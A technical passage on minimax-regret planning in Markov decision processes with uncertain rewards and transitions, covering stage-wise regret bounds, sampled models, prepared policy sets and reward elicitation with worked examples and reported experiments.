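The forecast gives a clear day 80%, an eastern storm 5% and a western storm 15%, and up to 20 percentage points may move between them. The worst case for the first plan moves 20 points to the eastern storm, 15 from the western storm and 5 from the clear day. The first plan's regret against the second is then $0.25 \times 370 = 92.5$. The after-the-fact bound is also 92.5, because no plan is cheaper than the second on either type of day that remains possible. Planning for the average forecast selects the first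 plan, whose worst-case regret is about 10% higher than the second plan's.

The first plan has no regret until about 2.9 percentage points can move, because until then it is optimal under every allowed forecast. Sanabria also gives a bound with the same form as the width bound, equal to twice the permitted change times the fastest rate at which costs can respond. This bound is positive for any permitted change, however small, so it does not capture the threshold. Likewise, if the central policy is optimal for every reward in the set, its maximum regret is 0, but the width bound for MDPs is still $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

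Sanabria tested the approach on New York taxi data, choosing a fleet size from one year's records and measuring its regret in a later year. The computed worst-case regret was at least as large as the actual regret in three of the four tests. In the test that included Hurricane Sandy, the worst case was 6,387 cost units and the actual regret was 1,107. In the test that failed, the worst case was 2,028 and the actual regret was 3,234. The guarantee did not apply in that test because the later year's distribution was about 1.4 times as far from the earlier records as the model allowed.

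## Stage-by-stage and sampled bounds when transitions are uncertain too

The bounds so far assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. A policy then has one vector of occupancy frequencies, whatever the rewards are. If the transitions are uncertain too, a policy's occupancy frequencies vary between possible models (MDPs with specific transitions and rewards), and its value is no longer linear in the unknown rewards and transition probabilities. The planner can still bound minimax regret from above by working backwards one step at a time, and from below by considering a finite sample of models.

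### Why regret does not split into steps

The usual way to find a policy's worst-case value under rectangular uncertainty is to work backwards. In the two-state example in the box, the adversary first chooses $x$ and $y$ to minimize the planner's reward in state 2. That minimum becomes the value of reaching state 2 in the calculation for state 1. This gives the correct worst-case value because $x$ and $y$ affect the policy's value only through state 2.

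Regret has a similar equation, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, introduce for problems with costs in place of rewards. For a single model with optimal state values $V$ and action values $Q$, the gap $G(s,a) = V(s) - Q(s,a)$ is what the planner loses by taking $a$ once in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If she takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, her regret from that state is

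$$\mathrm{Reg}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl[\,G(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mathrm{Reg}(s')\Bigr].$$

She loses the gap at this step, and then whatever her policy loses from the next state onwards.

The equation is exact for one known model, but not when the adversary maximises each step separately, because the gap in an early state depends on the optimal value of later states, and therefore on their rewards. Take "go, then toss a fair coin" on the box. In state 2 the expected gap is half the difference between $x$ and $y$, which reaches 0.5 at $x = 1$, $y = 0$. In state 1, going is a mistake only if both rewards are below 0.4, and the gap reaches 0.4 at $x = y = 0$. A stage-by-stage adversary can use $x = y = 0$ in state 1 and $x = 1$, $y = 0$ in state 2, so the recursion gives $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. The true maximum regret is 0.5. If $x = y = 0$, the coin toss loses nothing in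 state 2, and if $x = 1$, going was the right choice.

The result is still a valid upper bound, because the adversary may always use the same reward function in both states. It also improves a good deal if the planner chooses her policy to minimise it. If she plays safe with probability $q$ and otherwise goes and tosses the coin, the recursion on the box gives

$$\max\{0.6\,q,\; 0.4(1-q)\} + 0.5(1-q),$$

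which is smallest at $q = 0.4$, where it equals 0.54. The same policy minimises the recursion on the other two sets.

| | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion, coin toss | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| True maximum regret of the coin toss | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Recursion, policy that minimises it | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| True minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

On the band and the equal set, these bounds are tighter than the 0.5 from McCormick envelopes, because the recursion keeps the coupling between $x$ and $y$ within each step and drops it only between steps. They are easy to compute here because the example is tiny, but in a large MDP with a polytope of rewards, finding the largest gap in a single state can be as hard as the adversary's original problem. The recursion is therefore mainly useful when the planner has a finite list of models and can solve each one in advance.

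### Longer stages

That is the setting of Rigter and colleagues. Each model on their list has its own costs and its own transitions, and an episode lasts until the planner reaches a goal state. Their algorithm first solves every model to get the gaps. It then sweeps through the states, updating an estimate $W(s)$ of the worst-case regret from each one:

$$W(s) \leftarrow \min_{\pi}\; \max_{m}\; \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl[\,G_m(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s')\Bigr],$$

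where $m$ ranges over the models. It repeats the sweeps until the estimates settle. The adversary in this calculation may switch models at every step.

Rigter and colleagues bound how much the switching can overstate a policy's maximum regret. Suppose the policy reaches the goal in at most $H$ steps on average, whatever the adversary does. Between any two models, let the expected cost of an action differ by at most $\delta_C$, the optimal value of a state by at most $\delta_V$, and the probability of any group of next states by at most $\delta_T$. If no action has an expected cost above $C_{\max}$, the overstatement is at most

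$$\bigl(\delta_C + 2\delta_V + 2\delta_T\, C_{\max} H\bigr)\,H.$$

The formula guarantees a small error only when the models are nearly alike. For the coin toss on the box, $\delta_C$ and $\delta_V$ are both 1, $\delta_T$ is 0 and $H$ is 2, so the formula gives a bound of 6, while the actual error is 0.4.

A better remedy is to make the adversary switch models less often. The planner chooses an option, here a policy to follow for $n$ steps, instead of a single action, and the adversary must keep one model for all $n$ steps. In the two-state example, $n = 2$ covers the whole episode, so the adversary has to use the same $x$ and $y$ in both states. The coin toss then gets its true value of 0.5 on the box, and the minimised bound is exact on all three sets.

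In longer problems, Rigter and colleagues prove that multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the minimised bound. In their proof, the policy inside an option can depend on everything that has happened since the option began, but in the program they solve, it can depend only on the current state and time step. With that restriction, the argument still works for going from one-step options to options of any length, but not, for example, from two steps to four.

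Each update now requires a small optimisation over option policies, which is a mixed-integer program if the policies are deterministic. Its size grows with the number of states that the process can reach in $n$ steps, which can grow exponentially in $n$. The total number of states matters less because it affects only how many of these programs the algorithm must solve. For randomised options, Rigter and colleagues approximate products of variables by piecewise-linear functions with three breakpoints, so the computed number is no longer strictly a bound. If the list of models is finite, the planner can easily fix this at the end by solving linear equations to evaluate her finished policy in each model. The largest regret she finds is the policy's exact maximum regret over the list.

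### How the options performed

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the first, a doctor chooses among three treatments over a week, and 15 models differ in how the patient responds. In the second, also with 15 models, a rescuer crosses a grid without knowing exactly where the swamps and obstacles are. In the third, an underwater glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea, with a different model for each of 12 hourly forecasts of the currents.

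*Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013), the source of one of the baselines, used sampling to extend minimax regret beyond uncertain rewards. Its approximation, cumulative expected myopic regret, adds up how far each action's immediate reward falls below the best immediate reward available in that state, and ignores where the action leads. In the two-state example, "safe" has a myopic regret of 0 under every reward function, because 0.4 is the best immediate reward in state 1. A planner who minimises myopic regret would therefore always choose "safe", although its maximum regret is 0.6.

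For the table below, Rigter and colleagues divided each policy's maximum regret over the listed models by the worst method's maximum regret on the same problem, then averaged the results over many random problems. Lower values are better.

| Method | Medical | Rescue | Glider | Time, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step options | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 5.0 s |
| Two-step options | 0.538 | 0.340 | 0.537 | 21.1 s |
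| Three-step options | 0.497 | 0.297 | 0.504 | 77.6 s |
| One-step options, randomised | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.557 | 4.6 s |
| Myopic regret, one step | 0.906 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 4.2 s |

Longer options helped in every case, but each extra step multiplied the computing time by three to four in the medical problems. On those problems, randomised one-step options did slightly better than deterministic two-step options in less than a quarter of the time, and they had the lowest maximum regret in a separate test with 100 new models. Rigter and colleagues still prefer longer deterministic options, because randomised ones became too slow as $n$ grew.

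Ahmed and colleagues also presented an exact integer program for the best deterministic policy that ignores history. It did well on the problems it could solve, but found no solution to the medical problems within the ten-minute limit. The three-step options sometimes beat it, which is possible because an option's policy may change from one time step to the next.

These figures rank policies but are little help in judging how tight the recursion's bound was. Judging that would require comparing the final $W$ with the same policy's true maximum regret, in the problem's own units of cost.

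### The claim of exactness

Rigter and colleagues originally claimed that one-step options give the exact minimax regret when the uncertainties are independent (rectangular). They reasoned that if the adversary can set the parameters of each state-action pair separately, she gains nothing by changing models along the way. The two-state example contradicts this, because its box is rectangular and the recursion still overstates minimax regret.

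Rigter and colleagues found the error themselves after publication. The version of the paper in Rigter's thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), marks the claim as incorrect, and an attached corrigendum explains the mistake. When the algorithm computes the gap at the current step, it takes the optimal value of the next states from the model chosen for that step, although the adversary may use another model from the next step on. Rigter and colleagues added the corrigendum to the preprint in February 2023, but the preprint's abstract still describes the method as exact for independent uncertainties.

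The method is therefore approximate for both independent and dependent uncertainties. Its value is still an upper bound on maximum regret over the listed models. The error formula and the result about longer options still hold. The experiments, which all used dependent uncertainties, are also unaffected.

An efficient exact method was always unlikely. The corrigendum cites a 2016 theorem by Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow that computing a policy's maximum regret is NP-hard even with independent uncertainties. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out that this proof also has a gap, since it works only under a restrictive condition on the policies, and they supply a proof without the condition. For models with known rewards and uncertain, rectangular transitions, they prove that checking whether a given policy's maximum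 regret stays below a threshold is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Deciding whether any policy stays below the threshold is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.

The proof for a given policy shows why independence doesn't make the problem easy. Engelen and colleagues turn a logical formula into an MDP in which the adversary assigns true or false to every occurrence of every variable. Because the uncertainty is rectangular, she may give two occurrences of the same variable different values. One policy tests whether her assignment satisfies every clause, and the other tests whether all occurrences of each variable agree. The rewards are set so that the difference between the two policies' values reaches 2 only if both tests can succeed together, which requires a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula. The adversary can set each uncertain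 choice freely, but both policies pass through the same choices, so she can't tailor a choice to one policy without affecting the other. When two policies share no uncertain choice, she can treat them separately, and comparing them takes only polynomial time.

This theorem rules out an algorithm that is both exact and efficient, unless P equals NP. The theorem alone would still allow the recursion to be exact but slow, since a rectangular set can contain exponentially many models, but the box rules that out.

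Uncertain transitions also remove a convenience that several earlier methods relied on. With uncertain rewards, every policy reaches its maximum regret at a corner of the reward set. Engelen and colleagues give a small counterexample for transitions. An action leads to a goal worth 2 with probability $1-x$, and to a waiting state with probability $x$. The discount factor is one half. From the waiting state, one policy goes back and tries again, while another gives up and earns nothing. Their values are

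$$\frac{1-x}{1-x/4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-x,$$

so giving up has regret $x(1-x)/(4-x)$. This is 0 at $x = 0$, where the planner never has to wait, and 0 again at $x = 1$, where trying again never succeeds. In between it rises to $7 - 4\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.072, at $x \approx 0.54$. A planner who checked only the two extreme values of $x$ would conclude that giving up costs nothing.

### Sampling models

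Ahmed and colleagues replace the full set of possible models with a finite sample and look for the policy whose largest regret over the sample is smallest. The parameters can depend on one another, because each sampled model fixes every transition and reward at once.

If the sampled models share their transitions, one linear program finds the best policy, as it does for any finite list of reward functions. If the transitions differ, the planner needs a separate vector of occupancy frequencies $f_m$ for each model $m$, and all of them have to come from the same policy:

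$$f_m(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{a'} f_m(s,a') \quad \text{for every } m, s \text{ and } a.$$

This constraint multiplies two unknowns. For a deterministic policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0 or 1, so the planner can express the same condition with binary variables and big-M constants. This gives a mixed-integer program that is exact for deterministic policies that ignore history. Rigter and colleagues report that a version with randomised policies could handle only very small problems. They also describe a 2017 method by Ahmed and colleagues that improves a policy step by step until it reaches a local optimum, but it works only if the number of time steps is fixed and the process never returns to an earlier state.

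When the transitions differ between models, the planner can learn which model she is in by observing what happens, so her best policy may depend on the past. A policy that ignores the past can have a higher maximum regret than one that uses it.

A sample restricts the adversary's choice of models, so its exact minimax regret is a lower bound. How tight the bound is depends on which models the sample contains. On the box, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ alone give the familiar 0.24, less than half of the true 0.5. Planning on the sample may also lead to a poor policy. Any policy that plays safe with probability 0.4 achieves 0.24 on these two reward functions, however it divides the remaining probability between left and right. Over the whole box, dividing it evenly gives a maximum regret of 0.54, while always turning left when the policy doesn't play safe gives 0.84.

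The lower bound can fail if the planner considers only deterministic policies. That restriction raises the result while sampling lowers it, so the result may be above or below the true value, which is 0.5 here. The best deterministic policy has a regret of 0.4 with the sample $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but 0.6 with the sample $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An integer program of this kind therefore gives a lower bound only on the regret that deterministic policies can achieve.

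The same caution applies to running the stage-by-stage recursion on a sample. The recursion overstates regret and the sample understates it, so a planner who knows only that her models are a sample cannot use the result as a bound in either direction. For example, the recursion gives 0.24 on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but 0.54 on all four corners of the box.

Random sampling tends to miss the reward functions where regret is highest. The coin toss has a regret above 0.45 on only 1% of the box, near the corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Fifteen uniform draws all miss that region 86% of the time, and 100 draws all miss it 37% of the time. Rigter and colleagues chose their 15 models with a procedure from Ahmed and colleagues that aims to cover the possibilities. This is more sensible than drawing at random when the worst case matters.

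Fresh samples can support a weaker guarantee. Suppose the planner chooses a policy, then independently draws 100 new models and records the highest regret among them. She can be 95% confident that the chance of drawing a model with higher regret than this is at most 3%. This may be enough if the sampling distribution reflects how often each model occurs. But it doesn't limit how high the regret of those models can be, so it is not an upper bound on maximum regret.

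### Policies prepared in advance

So far the planner has had to act without learning which model is true. Lutz and colleagues instead let the planner find out before acting. A rescue team may not know in advance which roads a disaster will block, but it can inspect the area before it sets out. If the team had a plan for every possible layout, it would have no regret. But somebody has to write each plan, get it approved and train people to carry it out, so the team may be able to prepare only a few.

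With $k$ prepared policies and a finite list of models, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\; \max_{m}\; \min_{i}\; \bigl(V_m^* - V_m(\pi_i)\bigr),$$

where $V_m^*$ is the best achievable value in model $m$ and $V_m(\pi_i)$ is the value of policy $\pi_i$ there. Lutz and colleagues require these deterministic policies to ignore history, because a policy with memory could work out which model it was in and then follow a different plan for each, so it would amount to several policies in one.

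In the two-state example, if the planner learns $x$ and $y$ before acting and can prepare only deterministic policies, its worst-case regret is as follows.

| Policies prepared | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On both the box and the band, her best pair of policies is "go, then left" and "go, then right". The pair's worst-case regret is 0.4, which occurs when both turns are worthless, because neither policy plays safe. If she may also prepare randomised policies, she can reduce the worst-case regret on the box to 0.24 with two policies that each play safe with probability 0.4. Otherwise, one turns left and the other turns right.

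Lutz and colleagues solve the general problem exactly with an algorithm called KAPS. Any $k$ policies divide the models into $k$ groups, according to which of the policies is best for each model. An outer search assigns models to groups, and an inner search finds the minimax-regret policy for each group. A lower bound on the regret for two models also holds for every group that contains both. If that bound is high, KAPS can discard every grouping that puts the two together, so it assigns the models that conflict most first.

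In the experiments, adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, and two policies often brought it close to zero. This pattern does not hold in general, since on the box the second policy reduces regret by 0.2 and the third by 0.4. With only one policy, KAPS solves the same problem as the integer program of Ahmed and colleagues. Its solutions were about as good as those of existing methods, and it proved them optimal substantially more often. These proofs cover only the listed models and deterministic policies, so the limits on sampled bounds apply to them too.

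Engelen and colleagues study the same idea for a continuous range of models. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1, and the planner may calibrate it to any multiple of 1/8. A calibration $c$ succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single calibration is 1/2, with a worst-case regret of 1/4. They show that preparing calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1 lowers this regret to 1/16. Preparing only 1/4 and 3/4 also gives 1/16, which agrees with Lutz and colleagues' finding about the second policy.

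Checking such a set of policies is harder than checking one. Engelen and colleagues prove that, even with rectangular uncertainty and no loops, this check is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers. Their regret measure assumes that the planner ends up with the best of the prepared policies for the true model. Their method uses a selection rule that doesn't identify the model beforehand. The rule tries the policies in operation and increasingly favours those that do well, so the planner also bears the losses from the trials.

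## How reward structure and user answers tighten the bounds

The methods so far take the reward set as given. If a planner can question the person whose preferences the rewards describe, she can also shrink the set. Each answer adds a constraint, and she can stop asking once some policy's maximum regret is small enough. This process, called reward elicitation, requires recalculating regret after every answer.

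### What an answer can do to minimax regret

Let $\mathcal{R}'$ be the part of the reward set $\mathcal{R}$ that remains after an answer. For any policy $f$, the adversary has fewer reward functions to choose from, so $\mathrm{MR}_{\mathcal{R}'}(f) \le \mathrm{MR}_{\mathcal{R}}(f)$. This holds for every $f$, so it still holds when the planner minimises each side:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{R}') \;\le\; \mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{R}).$$

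A true answer therefore never raises minimax regret, but it may leave it unchanged. Suppose the game restricted to a list $L$ of adversary choices has value $\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal{R})$. If every reward function in $L$ is consistent with the answer, $L$ gives the same lower bound for $\mathcal{R}'$, so minimax regret does not change.

In the two-state example on the box, the reward functions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are enough to make minimax regret 0.5. If the user says that $x + y$ is at least 1, her answer rules out half the box but keeps both of these points, so minimax regret is still 0.5. The same is true if she says that $x + y$ is exactly 1, which leaves only a line segment.

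After an answer, the planner can keep her old upper bounds, since the maximum regret of a fixed policy cannot rise, but her old lower bounds may no longer be valid. Suppose she has solved the box by constraint generation and then learns that $x$ is at least 0.5. If she leaves the reply $(0,1)$ on the list, the master problem still returns 0.5, although the true minimax regret is now 1/3. She has to delete every reply that violates the new constraint, but she can restart from the rest.

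### Bound queries

A bound query has the form "is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?" The user only has to compare the reward with $b$, not give its exact value. If $b$ is the midpoint of the reward's current range, either answer at least halves that range. When every reward has its own interval, the reward set remains a box.

The table gives the minimax regret in the two-state example before and after the question "is $x$ at least 0.5?"

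| | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| After "yes" | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After "no" | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

On the equal set, one answer gives the planner information about both turns, and after a "yes" the planner knows to go because going always beats playing safe. But coupling can also make an answer less useful. Minimax regret drops less on the band than on the box, whichever answer the user gives. A "yes" on the band leaves $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$ in the set, which are two of the three reward functions that force the original value of 0.32.

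The planner could make a table like this for every question she might ask, then choose the question with the smallest minimax regret after the less helpful answer. But she would have to solve the hard minimax regret problem twice per question, once for each answer, and a large MDP has hundreds of possible questions.

### Choosing the question

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier compared two rules that need much less computation. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the width of the range that the reward set allows for $r(s,a)$. "Halve largest gap" asks about the reward with the largest $\Delta(s,a)$. "Current solution" takes the minimax-regret policy $f$ and the adversary's comparison policy $g$, which the planner has already computed, and asks about the reward with the largest

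$$\max\{f(s,a),\, g(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a).$$

Both rules use the midpoint as the bound.

The weights come from the adversary's gain, $r\cdot(g-f)$. Moving one reward across its whole range changes this gain by at most $|g(s,a)-f(s,a)|\,\Delta(s,a)$. If neither policy ever takes action $a$ in state $s$, the reward for doing so doesn't affect the comparison between them, however uncertain it is.

Suppose the true rewards in the two-state example are $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.3$, and the planner starts with the box.

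| Question | Answer | Minimax regret afterwards | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0.5 | Left 1/2, right 1/2 |
| Is $x$ at least 0.5? | Yes | 0.333 | Left 2/3, right 1/3 |
| Is $y$ at least 0.5? | No | 0 | Left |

After two questions, left is at least as good as right and better than safe under every remaining reward function. The planner still knows each reward only to within 0.5, but more precision wouldn't change her decision.

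Both rules can produce this run, but "current solution" does so only if the solver breaks a tie in favor of the comparison with right. After the first answer, the adversary achieves the same regret by comparing with right at $(0.5,1)$ or with left at $(1,0)$. If the solver returned the comparison with left, "current solution" would ask about $x$ again.

The rules diverge if state 2 has a third turn with a reward somewhere between $-2$ and 0. Playing safe always beats this turn, so neither the planner nor the adversary uses it, and it has no weight under "current solution". That rule can finish with the same two questions, leaving 75% of the total interval length. "Halve largest gap" selects the useless turn for its first question because that turn has the widest interval. It needs three or four questions in all, which leave 50% or 37.5% of the total length, respectively.

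Regan and Boutilier found the same pattern on random MDPs, reaching zero regret after fewer than 100 queries on average. At that point, 15.6% of the total interval length remained with "halve largest gap" and 67.8% with "current solution", so the planner may need to know little about the rewards to find an optimal policy.

"Current solution" can also waste questions. Suppose every policy in the example also collected an unknown starting payment between $-1$ and 1. The payment cancels out of every regret, but the rule would still select it for the first question because both policies collect it and its range is wide. Weighting each range by $|g(s,a) - f(s,a)|$ instead would avoid this particular mistake.

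The rule always finds a reward to ask about while minimax regret is positive. Suppose the planner knew every reward that $f$ or $g$ collects. Then $g$ would beat $f$ by the same positive amount under every reward function in the set, and she could lower her maximum regret by switching to $g$. This contradicts the choice of $f$ as the minimax-regret policy. The argument requires the exact $f$ and $g$, so it may fail when she uses an approximation.

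"Halve largest gap" has a stronger guarantee. If $n$ rewards start with intervals of width $\Delta$, then $kn$ questions reduce every width to at most $\Delta/2^k$. By the width bound, the central policy's maximum regret is then at most $\Delta/(2^k(1-\gamma))$. With 50 rewards, widths of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, 250 questions reduce this bound from 20 to 0.625. Other rules may still work better in practice. For one-shot decisions such as configuring a product, *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-Based Decision Problems* reports that an algorithm proven to reduce regret quickly did much worse than heuristic rules.

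### Allocating servers

The larger test in 2009 was a problem in autonomic computing, where software manages a computing system with little help from administrators. The planner divides resources among applications whose demand changes over time. A state records the current allocation and demand, and an action chooses the next allocation. Regan and Boutilier's instance had 90 states and 10 actions. Two applications sharing three units would give these numbers, for example, if units may stay idle and each application has three levels of demand, because there are then ten possible allocations and nine combinations of demand.

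Such an MDP has 900 state-action pairs, each with its own reward, so the number of questions matters. The wait between questions also matters, and the linear relaxation kept it short by computing regret in under three seconds.

Regret was close to zero after 200 queries. These queries covered about 12% of the state-action pairs, or roughly 108, an average of fewer than two queries per pair. The intervals for the other 790 or so rewards did not change. If all the intervals had started with the same width, at least 88% of the total width would have remained.

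The result is good evidence that a planner can find a good policy without asking about most of the rewards. It is weaker evidence that she can certify one, because the relaxation Regan and Boutilier used gives only a lower bound on regret.

### Additive rewards

Many reward functions have a structure that leaves far fewer than 900 numbers to learn. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, study rewards with additive independence, where each attribute of a state or action contributes its own amount regardless of the others. They develop query rules and both exact and approximate algorithms for robust policies, and evaluate them in autonomic computing and assistive technology.

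The effect on regret is easy to derive. Let $\theta_j$ be the unknown contribution of feature $j$, and let $b_j(s,a)$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The reward is then $r(s,a) = \sum_j \theta_j\, b_j(s,a)$, and a policy's value is

$$r\cdot f = \sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(f), \qquad \phi_j(f) = \sum_{s,a} b_j(s,a)\,f(s,a).$$

Here $\phi_j(f)$ is the expected discounted number of times the policy encounters feature $j$. Regret depends only on the differences $\phi_j(g) - \phi_j(f)$, so two policies that encounter every feature equally often have no regret against each other, even if they act differently. The planner can apply "current solution" to features by using $\phi_j$ as the weight instead of the occupancy frequencies.

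An additive reward function couples the rewards of state-action pairs that share a feature, so a single answer about $\theta_j$ narrows the possible rewards of every pair with feature $j$. If the planner ignored the coupling and gave each pair its own interval, her bounds would be looser and she would learn less from each answer. In the two-state example, she would replace the equal set with the box and have to ask about $x$ and $y$ separately.

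Additivity also allows other simple questions. Suppose a user says that a delay of two minutes is at most half as bad as a delay of four. If $\theta_2$ and $\theta_4$ are the (negative) rewards for these delays, her answer means $\theta_2 \ge \theta_4/2$. This constraint is linear, so the reward set remains a polytope, but it is no longer a box.

The additivity assumption may be false. If a delay bothers people more after an intrusive reminder than after a gentle one, no additive reward function describes their preferences. The true reward function then lies outside the set, so a bound computed over the set is not guaranteed to hold for it.

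### A hand-washing assistant

Regan and Boutilier use an additive reward function for a system called COACH, which helps people with dementia complete everyday tasks such as washing their hands. At each step the system can wait, give a verbal or visual prompt, or call a caregiver. A more intrusive prompt is more likely to get the person to the next step, but the chance of progress falls as the delay grows and is lower if a prompt has already failed at that step.

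The state records how many steps the person has finished, how long the current step has taken, and whether a prompt of some level has already failed. The reward is a sum of four terms: a large reward for completing the task, a small one for each step of progress, a small penalty for delay, and a penalty for each kind of prompt. Caregivers know roughly how these compare but not their exact values. For a 14-step task, the MDP has 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 unknown reward parameters.

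The list of nondominated policies grows quickly with reward dimension, and with twelve parameters it is still very long. To keep each regret computation under a second, Regan and Boutilier could use fewer than 5% of these policies.

Their method changes this short list while the caregiver is answering. As the reward set shrinks, some listed policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward function. The planner can test each listed policy $f$ with a linear program:

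$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}',\;\eta}\;\eta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \eta \le r\cdot(f - f') \quad\text{for every other listed } f'.$$

If the optimum is negative, then for every reward function that satisfies the constraints, some other listed policy beats $f$, and the planner can delete $f$. She can often skip the linear program if she recorded the reward function at which she first found $f$ to be optimal. If that reward function still satisfies all the constraints, $f$ stays on the list.

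In the two-state example, once the user has said that $x$ is at least 0.5, "safe" is worse than "go, then left" by at least 0.1, so the test removes it from the list. If she then says that $y$ is at most 0.5, "go, then right" can at best tie with "go, then left", which happens when $x = y = 0.5$. The test's optimum is then 0, so it keeps "go, then right" even though planning no longer requires it.

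Each deletion makes room for a new policy, which Regan and Boutilier find with the region-vertex method. They allow ten seconds for deleting and adding policies while the caregiver considers each question. The bound remains valid even if these updates do not yet reflect the latest answers, because a list's error on an earlier, larger reward set is at least as large as its error on the current one.

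The test compared this method with a list that never changed. To choose questions, Regan and Boutilier weighted each range only by the planner's occupancy frequencies. They added the list's error $\varepsilon$ to the computed minimax regret to get a valid upper bound, and measured progress by this bound as a percentage of its initial value.

| | Fixed list | Updated list |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to reach 20% of the initial bound | almost 35 | about 12 |
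| Final result | stalls near 18% after about 40 queries | reaches an optimal policy after about 60 queries |

The 60 queries amount to about five per reward parameter. The fixed list stalls because further answers cannot remove all of its error. As the reward set shrinks toward the caregiver's true reward function, the error approaches the difference in value, under that function, between the optimal policy and the best policy on the list. Unless the list includes an optimal policy, this difference is positive, and only adding policies can remove it.

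For this problem, solving the MDP at every corner of the reward set may be even simpler. If the 12 parameters start with separate intervals and each question concerns one parameter, the reward set is always a box with 4,096 corners. An answer that halves one interval creates 2,048 new corners, each requiring the planner to solve an ordinary MDP before the next question. That may have been too slow in 2011, but the work is easy to divide among many processors and the result has no error term.

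### When the planner may stop asking

Suppose the planner is willing to accept a maximum regret of $\tau$. She may stop once a valid upper bound on her policy's maximum regret is at most $\tau$. The bound can be loose, since a loose upper bound only makes her ask more questions than necessary. It can come from the exact subproblem, the optimum of a relaxed program or the width bound. With a partial list of nondominated policies, she can use the test that Regan and Boutilier give,

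$$\widetilde{\mathrm{MMR}} + \varepsilon \;\le\; \tau,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the list's error on the current reward set or on any earlier one.

Leaving out $\varepsilon$ makes the test unsafe. Regan and Boutilier compare only the computed minimax regret with $\tau$ in their pseudocode, but in the text they add $\varepsilon$ to it first. On the box, a list containing only "safe" and "go, then left" gives a computed minimax regret of 0.24. With $\tau = 0.25$, the pseudocode would stop after one question. If that question is whether $x$ is at least 0.5 and the answer is "no", the policy it returns still has a maximum regret of 0.84. The test in the text would not stop, because $\varepsilon$ is 0.6 here.

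A planner also can't justify stopping by the master value, the regret that alternating optimisation finds, or the regret at the reward function that a relaxation selects, because all of these may be small while the policy's true maximum regret is large. She can still use them to choose her questions, then run the integer subproblem once when she thinks she has finished. If this shows that the maximum regret is at most $\tau$, her result is as good as if she had used exact methods throughout. If it doesn't, she can use the adversary's reply to choose the next question.

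A lower bound can still show that she should continue. If a valid lower bound on minimax regret exceeds $\tau$, no policy meets her target on the current reward set, so she can meet it only with more information about the rewards.

### Comparisons and advice

All of this assumes that the user can answer correctly. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* argues that bound queries can be hard to answer. A caregiver may not know whether a gentle prompt is worth more than $-3$ on an abstract scale. The paper improves on an algorithm from Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*. That algorithm starts with only an ordering of the rewards and asks a tutor to compare bundles of them, such as whether receiving $r_1$ and $r_3$ is at least as good as receiving $r_2$ twice. A "yes" gives the linear constraint $r_1 +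 r_3 \ge 2r_2$. Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of such questions is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP.

The improved version asks fewer questions, partly because it doesn't immediately ask which of two actions is better when it cannot tell. A third action may turn out to beat both, which makes the question unnecessary. The algorithm also prioritizes questions whose answers would settle many others or cut the reward set roughly in half.

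Comparisons can be both easier to answer and more informative than bound queries. On the box, asking whether $x$ is at least $y$ reduces minimax regret from 0.5 to 0.24 whichever way the user answers. The bound query about $x$ can leave it as high as 0.333.

A user may find it even easier to tell the planner what to do. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) examines advice of the form "in this state, the best action is $a$". The planner can add such advice to the integer subproblem by fixing the switch for that action to 1, which restricts the adversary to reward functions for which the advice is correct.

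The resulting reward set need not be convex. In the two-state example, the advice "go" in state 1 means that $x$ or $y$ is at least 0.4. On the box, this removes a square at one corner and leaves an L-shaped region. Both reward functions that force minimax regret to be 0.5 remain in that region, so the advice doesn't reduce it. The advice "turn left" in state 2 means $x \ge y$ and reduces minimax regret to 0.24. Together, the two pieces of advice reduce it to 0.

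Benavent and Zanuttini also let the user name the outcome she hopes for. In their example, a driver prefers a longer road for its view of a canyon. If she says only "take that road", the navigation system may switch back to the shorter road as soon as it can. If she adds that she hopes to see the canyon, the system can infer that the view has value and keep to the longer road until she has seen it.

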